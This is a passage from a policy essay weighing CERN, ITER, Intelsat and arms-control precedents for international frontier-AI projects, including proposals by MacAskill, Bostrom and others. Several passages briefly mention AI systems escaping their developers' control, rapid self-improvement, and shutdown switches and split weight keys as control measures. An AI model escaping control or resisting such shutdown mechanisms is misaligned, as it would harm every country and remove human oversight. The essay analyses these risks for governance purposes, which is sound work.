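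But war can speed up organisations. Ukraine's manufacturers update their drones in weeks because the country is fighting for its survival. Ferguson lists four things that will determine military power, leaving nuclear weapons aside: the capacity to make drones, AI and its infrastructure, data for training military systems, and the political and organisational ability to use them all. He thinks the last may be the most important. A country could, by his account, lead in AI and still lose to one that reorganised its army faster. That makes a lead in AI alone less decisive, but a leading country that also reorganised quickly could be very dangerous.

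In a Forethought report, Hadshar and MacAskill describe AGI as a general-purpose technology that people will probably use mainly for commerce, and less for war or science. They may well be right about that, but a technology's main use doesn't determine whether it is strategically decisive. For example, most enriched uranium fuels power stations, but a small amount of it, enriched further, can destroy a city.

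Aschenbrenner also expects a large civilian market, but only after a dangerous period in which national security dominates, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in its 707 airliner. So far, though, companies have sold their models to the public first and to armed forces later. This is evidence for Hadshar and MacAskill's picture of how the industry would develop, though we can infer little from it about what a much more capable system could do.

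### What do governments believe?

A government can think that AI probably won't be decisive and still refuse to share it. Suppose that joining a shared project is worth 1 unit to the leading state, and that giving up a decisive lead would cost it 50. If it believes there is a chance *p* that its lead would turn out to be decisive, sharing is worthwhile only if

1 > 50*p*

so *p* has to be below 2 percent. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance between a modest gain and an enormous loss is what makes a government cautious. States that are behind have the opposite incentive, because the more decisive they think AI will be, the more they want a share in it. The same belief can therefore make the followers keen on a joint project and the leader unwilling.

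This is why the founding of a joint venture may depend more on whether governments believe AI is strategically decisive than on whether it is. Those beliefs can change abruptly, as Levin and Maas warned.

The American government's dispute with Anthropic offers some evidence of what the government believes. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, but the government refused to accept any restrictions (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military (US District Court for the Northern District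 of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

The California court ruled against the government in August. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from carrying out national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to do so,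 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The dispute shows that the Pentagon considers AI too important to let a supplier limit how the military uses it. A government that rejects two restrictions from an American company would probably object if foreign partners in a joint laboratory proposed similar ones, such as ITER's rule that members use shared technology only for peaceful purposes.

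But the Pentagon also barred Anthropic, a leading AI developer, from its supply chain. It is hard to imagine American officials in 1943 expelling Los Alamos from the war effort over the terms of a contract. The Pentagon could do without Claude because other American companies offered comparable models, which suggests that it saw Claude as an important but replaceable product. The decision may also have had little to do with AI's strategic value. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that officials wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government.

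Washington's wider policy doesn't look like preparation for a decisive weapon either. Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some form of AGI project, with the leading laboratories merged and Congress spending trillions of dollars on chips and electricity. That could still happen, but in December 2026 the laboratories are separate, competing companies. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. A government convinced that computing power would decide the next war would presumably sell less of it abroad, though it might still sell it to make other countries depend on American technology, which was part of the thinking behind Intelsat.

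Chatham House reports a stronger belief, describing the main prize in the competition between the United States and China as AGI or superintelligence that would give the winner an advantage no rival could match. Yet it also says that AI is still a peripheral concern for decision-makers and that the diplomats who would negotiate agreements are largely unaware of its implications. Both could be true if some officials and company leaders are convinced that AI will be decisive but have not yet persuaded the rest of their governments.

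It is harder to tell what Beijing believes. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. A government that thought AI was decisive would refuse such inspections, but so would one that wanted to protect its companies' trade secrets or objected to foreign inspectors on principle. The Soviet Union's objection to foreign access in 1946 was partly one of principle.

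This evidence suggests that governments treat frontier AI as strategically important and haven't ruled out that it will become decisive. Most of what Washington does is hard to square with the claim, which critics of the CERN comparison would like to make, that governments already see AI as they saw the bomb. But as the example with the 2 percent threshold shows, a leading state would hold back if it thought the worst case was reasonably likely, even if it wasn't convinced that AI would be decisive.

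### Where AI differs from both the bomb and the satellite

The dispute with Anthropic could hardly have happened over atomic bombs or satellite launches, because the American government controlled both. Chatham House points out that private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI, outside China's state-directed laboratories. It cites industry estimates that the largest cloud-computing companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. By comparison, Britain committed £100 million over two years when it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023.

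Private investment on this scale shows that investors expect AI to be profitable, not that anyone expects it to win wars, so it can't replace government spending as a measure of how decisive governments believe AI to be. Private investment also means that AI reaches foreign customers before governments have agreed on how to control it, whereas the atomic bomb had no commercial customers while diplomats were discussing the Baruch Plan in 1946.

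Civilian and military users also rely on the same models. When the Pentagon wanted a secure satellite network, it could buy its own satellites, separate from Intelsat's. Claude's military and civilian uses differ mainly in what people ask it to do and what its developer trains or permits it to do. Anthropic and the Pentagon couldn't agree on that boundary, even though they were in the same country and had worked together since 2024. Members of an international laboratory would have to agree on it with governments they trusted less.

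The remaining difference is that people can copy a model's weights. Aschenbrenner calls stolen weights "literally a copy of superintelligence". Abdul Qadeer Khan needed years and thousands of machines to turn his stolen centrifuge designs into enriched uranium. A thief with a model's weights and enough chips could run the model almost at once.

If rivals can steal a model, the leader may not stay far enough ahead to dominate anyone, which makes AI less likely to be decisive. But the risk of theft from partners also gives the leader more reason not to share. Both effects weaken over time because models age quickly. At a hearing in May, Judge Katsas said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A thief with an old copy would soon fall behind again, unless the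 stolen model was good enough at AI research to help build its own successor, as Aschenbrenner fears. Otherwise a lasting lead would depend on the chips, electricity and researchers that produce each new model, which can't be copied the way a model can.

### Would a shared danger bring rivals together?

Advocates can accept that the military stakes are high and still argue that AI gives rivals a reason to cooperate that particle physics and satellites never did. An AI system that escaped its developers' control might harm the country that built it as badly as any other. According to Ferguson, Anthropic called for a pause in June 2026 because it was concerned that its models might be approaching a level of self-improvement that nobody could manage. This argument fits Lieshout's point that a common disaster can make a lopsided deal acceptable.

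The earlier example can include such a disaster. Suppose that losing control of AI would cost each state 100 units, and that the leading state sees a 10 percent chance that its lead would be decisive. If the joint project lowers the chance of disaster by *r*, sharing is worthwhile when

1 + 100*r* > 50 × 0.1

so *r* has to be more than 4 percentage points. It isn't enough for the government to agree that AI is dangerous. It also has to think that this particular project would make AI noticeably safer. If it suspects its partner of running a second, secret project, it will expect less safety from sharing and a greater risk of being overtaken.

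Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously but calls an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments understand AI well enough to fear it, they will also understand that falling months behind could leave them behind permanently. Either could break out of an agreement and race to superintelligence, and each would expect the other to try. He wants a coalition of democracies to build up a healthy lead and use part of it for safety, because a country could safely slow down with a lead of two years but not two months.

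His argument assumes that the winner could control what it had built. If governments came to believe that nobody could, they would see no military advantage in getting there first and would have little reason to break out. He expects the belief that AI is dangerous to arrive together with the belief that it is a usable weapon, but an accident might convince officials only of the danger. Or they may conclude that their own engineers can manage the risk and the other side's can't, in which case they will race even harder.

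Breaking out may also be harder than he suggests. He expects the largest training clusters to need about 100 gigawatts of power, and no government could hide such a site from satellites. Ferguson thinks reliable verification is nearly impossible because states can conceal or falsify software and training data. Ferguson is right about drones and small models, which anyone can assemble from parts already on the market, but inspectors would have a much better chance of finding the next very large training run. They might still miss a smaller project that started from existing weights.

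Critics of the argument from shared danger point to the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was well known, and many scientists and officials expected an arms race that could end in catastrophe. The plan still failed, so fear of a common disaster was evidently not enough to make the United States and the Soviet Union share the technology that threatened them both.

The two dangers aren't quite the same, however. A state with atomic bombs mainly had to fear that an enemy would choose to use its own, and it could hope to prevent that by threatening to retaliate. A state can't deter an AI system that its own laboratory has lost control of, so building more AI offers less protection than building more bombs did. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb in 1946, whereas Ferguson thinks China's AI industry is approaching parity with America's. If Zaidi and Dafoe are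 right that a deal would have been easier between equals, the conditions for one are somewhat better now. But the danger was beyond dispute in 1946, while many officials today aren't sure that AI could escape human control.

Fear eventually produced agreements about nuclear weapons. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Chatham House expects that serious governance of AI may also come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. But the test ban came 17 years after the Baruch Plan, and it limited what each country did with its own weapons without requiring them to build anything together. A crisis over AI might also push governments apart, if they blamed each other's laboratories.

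## What can the three precedents still support?

If the critics are largely right, the success of CERN, ITER and Intelsat is almost no evidence that the United States and China would build frontier AI together. Most of the detailed proposals published since 2025 don't depend on such evidence, because they copy particular rules, leave out one or both countries, or ask governments to share only work that matters less to their militaries.

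### Borrowing the rules

A government can copy Intelsat's voting rules without believing that other governments will agree to them. Hatz makes a similar point about comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, several of which are useful even if the two aren't very alike. For example, nuclear history gives people concepts to think with, and an ambitious proposal sounds less absurd if governments once took a similar one seriously. CERN and Intelsat can help in the same way, since both are counterexamples to the claim that no country would let others outvote it on equipment it had helped to pay for.

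It is harder to know whether a borrowed rule would hold when more is at stake. Suppose membership in a joint venture is worth 10 units a year to the country that hosts its equipment, and the host expects to stay a member for ten years. If seizing the equipment would gain the host 30 units but forfeit the 100 from membership, it will accept losing an occasional vote. If the equipment runs an AI system and sole control is worth 500, the host will seize it unless its share of the benefits has also grown to more than 50 a year. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a rule's good record in physics or satellites doesn't settle whether it would hold for frontier AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) expects governance structures to come under great strain if AI starts to improve very rapidly, so a good structure also has to last through that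 period.

The United States accepted Intelsat's interim agreement knowing that its technical lead would probably shrink before the members negotiated permanent terms. William MacAskill borrows the idea of interim terms for the draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. But the leading country's advantage might grow during those years. Its partners would then be negotiating from a much weaker position than at the start, so they might do better to settle the most important terms first. MacAskill wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where it can, which is a reason to wait, but waiting would favour whoever controlled most of the project.

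### A project among allies

MacAskill calls his plan "Intelsat for AGI". The founders would be the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence, and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. They would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that the project would be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the political idea behind the plan, which is that other countries get real influence over a small number of decisions and the United States runs everything else.

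The United States would own 52 percent of the project and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that hadn't trained large models without permission or attacked a member. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies couldn't vote, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

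If no country had yet bought any of the 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent. That is just over two-thirds, so only the other founders, whose agreement is also required, could stop it from making major decisions alone. The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, not the founders' agreement. This is presumably an oversight, since he wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence.

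The record of allied ventures is better evidence for this plan than Intelsat's own history, because allies have sometimes shared weapons. But the United States also stopped sharing atomic research with Britain once the bomb worked. To guard against a similar betrayal, MacAskill would put half of the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six agreed. This would give allies much more control than the F-35's partners have, since the United States won't show them the aircraft's source code. But dividing the weights protects a stored copy better than a running one, because a computer has to use the weights to run the model. To protect a running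 copy, the founders would need secure hardware that hid the weights even from whoever controlled the building.

MacAskill thinks the United States might accept all this to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten, for example, to withhold the machines that make chips. He considers the project more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, than if they see AI as only comparable to electricity or flight. Critics would expect the opposite, because a leading country that thinks AI will be decisive has the most to lose by sharing it. He answers that the other countries would also be more desperate, and that the United States would still control most of what happened. Keeping that control would make the plan easier for the United States to accept, but would give its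 partners less protection.

It is much less clear why China would accept the plan. MacAskill encourages China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse that. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make Chinese membership more likely. If China stayed outside but stopped training frontier models, it would get limited access to the project's models, promises to respect its sovereignty and a share of the 10 percent. The project would divide half of that 10 percent equally between countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about 17 percent of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9 percent of the project. In return it would give up a national AI effort that is close behind America's. If it refused, members would exclude it from AI-related trade, which would hurt China but might convince it to race harder.

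MacAskill writes that the plan lets the United States "entrench its dominance in AI", and Soviet leaders suspected much the same of the Baruch Plan. He lists racing or conflict with China as a disadvantage compared with a UN-led project, though he considers a UN-led project less feasible. The critics' objection therefore doesn't apply while allies are deciding whether to join, but it applies again when they ask China to stop. MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress and is sure that many of its specifics are wrong. He doesn't currently plan to pursue this line of research.

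### A project without the United States and China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier models together, without either of the two leading powers. Bridge powers are countries that have good researchers, data and computing infrastructure but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. The memo's 29 co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Holger Hoos of the European CERN for AI campaign, and Hatz.

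Abecassis and colleagues argue that without a joint project, such countries must either rely on American or Chinese suppliers, which can cut them off, raise prices or copy their data, or avoid those suppliers' models and let their economies and armed forces fall behind. A joint project would let them share the cost of training, which is roughly the same however many people use the model. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the most expensive training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, but they also mention forecasts several times higher.

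In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had combined computing power equivalent to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7 percent of the American total of 1,079,000. Abecassis and colleagues don't think the project needs to match American spending. It could concentrate on better algorithms and reliability, and it might recruit researchers who work abroad. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American companies long ago, many of whom might not want to return.

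The memo cites CERN and Airbus as precedents for "similar multilateral projects", and elsewhere adds ITER, Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. In the notes, Abecassis and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no direct precedent, and that governments would have to adapt the earlier ventures significantly to move fast enough. They mainly want to borrow CERN's practice of scaling contributions to each member's means. Members could provide money, chips, data or staff, and get access to the models in proportion.

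The criticism applies only weakly to this plan, because no leader has to share its advantage and most of the likely members have little reason to fear an attack from one another. Airbus is also a better precedent than CERN, because European countries used it to catch up with American manufacturers in a commercial market. But many of the same countries also built ELDO's rocket, which never put a satellite into orbit, so any estimate of a joint AI laboratory's chances should count both Airbus and ELDO.

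Military stakes return if the project succeeds. Abecassis and colleagues expect the project to strengthen its members' armed forces, and they advise against relying on foreign models for defence planning. Members would therefore have to agree on who could use the model for war, and they couldn't follow CERN in publishing everything. They might not quarrel much over a model well behind the frontier, but if it was among the best in the world, the strongest member might begin to wonder whether it still needed the others, as the United States did in 1946.

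The history of Intelsat and European uranium enrichment also suggests two ways the United States could threaten the project. It could put conditions on the American-designed chips the project would depend on, much as it reserved the right in the 1960s to refuse rockets to countries that wanted satellites competing with Intelsat. It could also undercut the project by selling good AI cheaply, just as its offer of enriched uranium weakened the case for a European plant in 1956. Neither would necessarily end the project. France and Germany eventually got their own rocket, and the fear of dependence on American fuel later helped to create Urenco.

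### Safety research and shared computing

Some joint projects would require much less. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries, particularly poorer ones, a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). CERN is a fair precedent for this. Its members share equipment that they couldn't afford alone, and a basic pool of chips would be far too small to threaten anyone's lead. Hoos and Irgens would object to calling the pools a CERN because they would have no single centre, but a looser arrangement is easier to agree on because it is less ambitious.

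Joint safety research, as in the laboratory Ho and colleagues proposed, is a harder case because safety and capability research overlap. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its users didn't want, but also more useful to a company or an army. Better methods for understanding a model's inner workings could help researchers find dangerous behaviour or fix a weakness that limited the model's performance. A rival that received only safety research might therefore still be able to use it to make its own models more capable.

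Nuclear weapons raised a similar problem. Jeffrey Ding argues, in a study that Hatz reviews, that two governments each risk exposing sensitive information when they cooperate on complex safety technology. Some people have proposed an AI equivalent of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without authorization. Such a lock might have to be closely integrated with the system it protects, so two governments could struggle to develop one together without exposing their models.

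Hatz reports that in one model of technology races, investment in safety can increase the overall danger because developers become willing to release less mature systems sooner. Safety research can still be worthwhile, but a joint laboratory wouldn't automatically slow the race between its members.

Forethought's series proposes separating types of capability from each other, rather than safety from capability. An international project would restrict the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encourage others that might help people manage the risks, such as forecasting and reasoning about ethics. Companies could then keep working on much of what they sell. Forethought acknowledges that this may not be technically feasible. A system that reasons and writes software well enough for most commercial work may already be a good AI researcher, and its developers would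 have to remove its research ability without damaging the rest.

The safest activities to share are those that don't require access to anyone's best model and don't make models much more useful. Reporting accidents and near misses mostly qualifies, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in Barbados for more openness about them. Some kinds of testing also qualify. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield notes that the British and American AI safety institutes agreed to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Neither government risked much by agreeing, because anyone could already use the model. CERN's history would lead one to expect this sort of cooperation, but the agreement doesn't show that the two governments would let each other examine a secret model.

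### Selling shares instead of signing a treaty

Bostrom proposes an open global investment model so that governments don't have to build a joint laboratory. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. Rivals would then have a stake in the winner, which might make them a little less desperate to win themselves. In one version, ordinary shares carry one vote each and other classes carry 10 or 1,000, and only citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI can buy the shares with more votes.

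An appendix compares this with projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat.

| Model | Owners | Funding | Main drawbacks, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project for AGI | One government | That government | Excludes the rest of the world and may concentrate power |
| CERN for AGI | Several governments | Those governments | Hard to protect from spies, slow to set up, may not keep up with companies |
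| Intelsat for AGI | Governments, in proportion to investment | Those governments | Slow to negotiate and expensive for members |
| Open global investment | Investors worldwide | Mostly private money and existing state funds | The host government might seize the company or restrict sales |

Bostrom's main objection to a CERN for AGI, which is close to the critics' argument, is that staff from many countries would have access to secrets worth stealing, a problem that fundamental physics doesn't have. He also points out that none of the four models would stop anyone from running a competing project. The Soviet Union set up Intersputnik despite Intelsat, and a monopoly on AGI would need a separate agreement or some way to hold rivals back. He does see advantages in the joint projects, since great powers might find a CERN for AGI more acceptable than an American company, and members of an Intelsat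 for AGI could keep their profits out of reach of American tax.

Bostrom also argues that global share ownership would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of the world's people who live outside the United States. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, a project owned equally by all Americans scores about 0.96. He estimates that global share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. Both are extremely unequal, and a poor country that couldn't afford shares would have little influence under either.

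The model depends on governments respecting property rights when AGI is within reach. Bostrom prefers these rights to a new treaty because investors have plenty of experience of them. But most of that experience comes from peacetime and ordinary industries, so the critics' objection applies here too. During both world wars, the United States seized German-owned businesses and patents. Bostrom also notes that the US government can block foreigners from gaining control of an American arms manufacturer, or limit their votes and access to information. As AI became more important to the military, Washington would probably extend similar limits to AI companies, and Chinese investors would be the first to lose their votes.

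Bostrom anticipates this and suggests making a seizure physically difficult. Several countries could hold digital keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending approval. If there were nine countries and four approvals were required, for instance, a shutdown would take six countries acting together. That is less fragile than giving each country its own switch. He also admits that the current promise of profits and votes is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own projects. He claims only that shares would make them race slightly less than they would against a national American project, which is plausible and much easier to defend.

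### Red lines and inspectors

The essayist who called a CERN for AI a distraction in 2026 thinks the obstacle to safe AI is a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research won't supply. The version governments might fund, a laboratory to catch up with the leaders in AI, would do little for safety. A pause and merger of the leading companies would do more, but is unrealistic. The essayist therefore wants governments to agree first on red lines that no AI developer may cross, and then to create a body like the IAEA to check compliance.

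Under this approach, leading states would accept limits without teaching their rivals anything, so the arms control record is more relevant than CERN's. But the essay's history is selective. It cites the nuclear inspection system as a precedent for agreeing on rules before creating an institution, yet governments founded the inspection agency, the IAEA, in 1957, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970.

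Belfield defends a similar body against three common objections. The first is that governments don't agree about AI's risks, and he answers that joint testing would produce evidence about them. The second is that nobody can inspect software as they inspect uranium. He answers that training a frontier model requires enormous buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips from very few suppliers. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The third objection is that the IAEA failed. Belfield considers it quite successful, and notes that its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, so an AI agency could also start small.

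The trouble is that inspection can itself be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might secretly build a weapon and another that tries to catch it. Suppose that each attempt has probability λ of succeeding, at which point everyone finds out, and that the other state otherwise detects it with probability τ. The cheating comes to light with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving aside the discount for future gains, an agreement without inspections can hold only if

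[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × value of the agreement ≥ λ × gain from the weapon − cost of the attempt

With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for the agreement, 60 for the weapon and 1 for the attempt, the right-hand side is 5. If spies and satellites detect a failed attempt 20 percent of the time, the left-hand side is 2.8, and the state cheats. If inspectors could raise detection to 50 percent and change nothing else, the left-hand side would be 5.5 and the agreement could hold. But inspectors may also learn where the state is weak and how to attack it, so it may refuse to let them in. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined arms control between the world wars, during the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

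The most successful arms agreement between the wars limited large warships, which governments could count through spying, without inspections. Large data centres resemble warships in this respect. Counting them and measuring their electricity use reveals few secrets, but examining the models inside could reveal more or make the models easier to steal. A ban on very large training runs therefore looks more feasible than a limit on what models can do.

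The IAEA is also a selected precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let it inspect all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian facilities to open. Its record shows that leading states can agree to have others inspected. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China, and the IAEA has no experience of doing that at facilities they haven't chosen to open, just as CERN has no experience of sharing a weapon. According to Hatz, one study in her review argues that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

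Agreements in which the superpowers inspected each other are closer precedents, but few remain. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Even the study's list leaves out negotiations that collapsed, so it can't show how likely an attempt is to succeed.

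*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. Both have inspectors, but the biological weapons treaty doesn't, and Wan and colleagues note that major powers blocked an attempt to add verification in 2001. Biological research, like AI, is mostly civilian and easy to redirect. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) took a better approach by comparing successes with failures, and concluded that arms control depends on how a weapon's military value compares with the horror it inspires, and on whether political conditions make an agreement feasible. The first factor counts against controlling AI, since armies value it highly and most of its uses don't horrify anyone.

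Support for an inspectorate is nevertheless growing. In Barbados, Guterres asked governments to create within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. But when President Trump brought leading technology executives together in September, the agreement they signed focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

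People who prefer a national "Manhattan Project for AI" are also citing a success. The Manhattan Project is famous because it produced a bomb in time to use it. Germany's wartime atomic programme produced no bomb, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state effort in the 1980s to build intelligent computers, fell well short of its aims. The Manhattan Project is closer than CERN to AI's possible military stakes, so low stakes can't explain its success. It is good evidence that a rich government can build a decisive weapon quickly, but a poor model of democratic control. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, as Bostrom points out, and Harry Truman learned of it only after becoming president.
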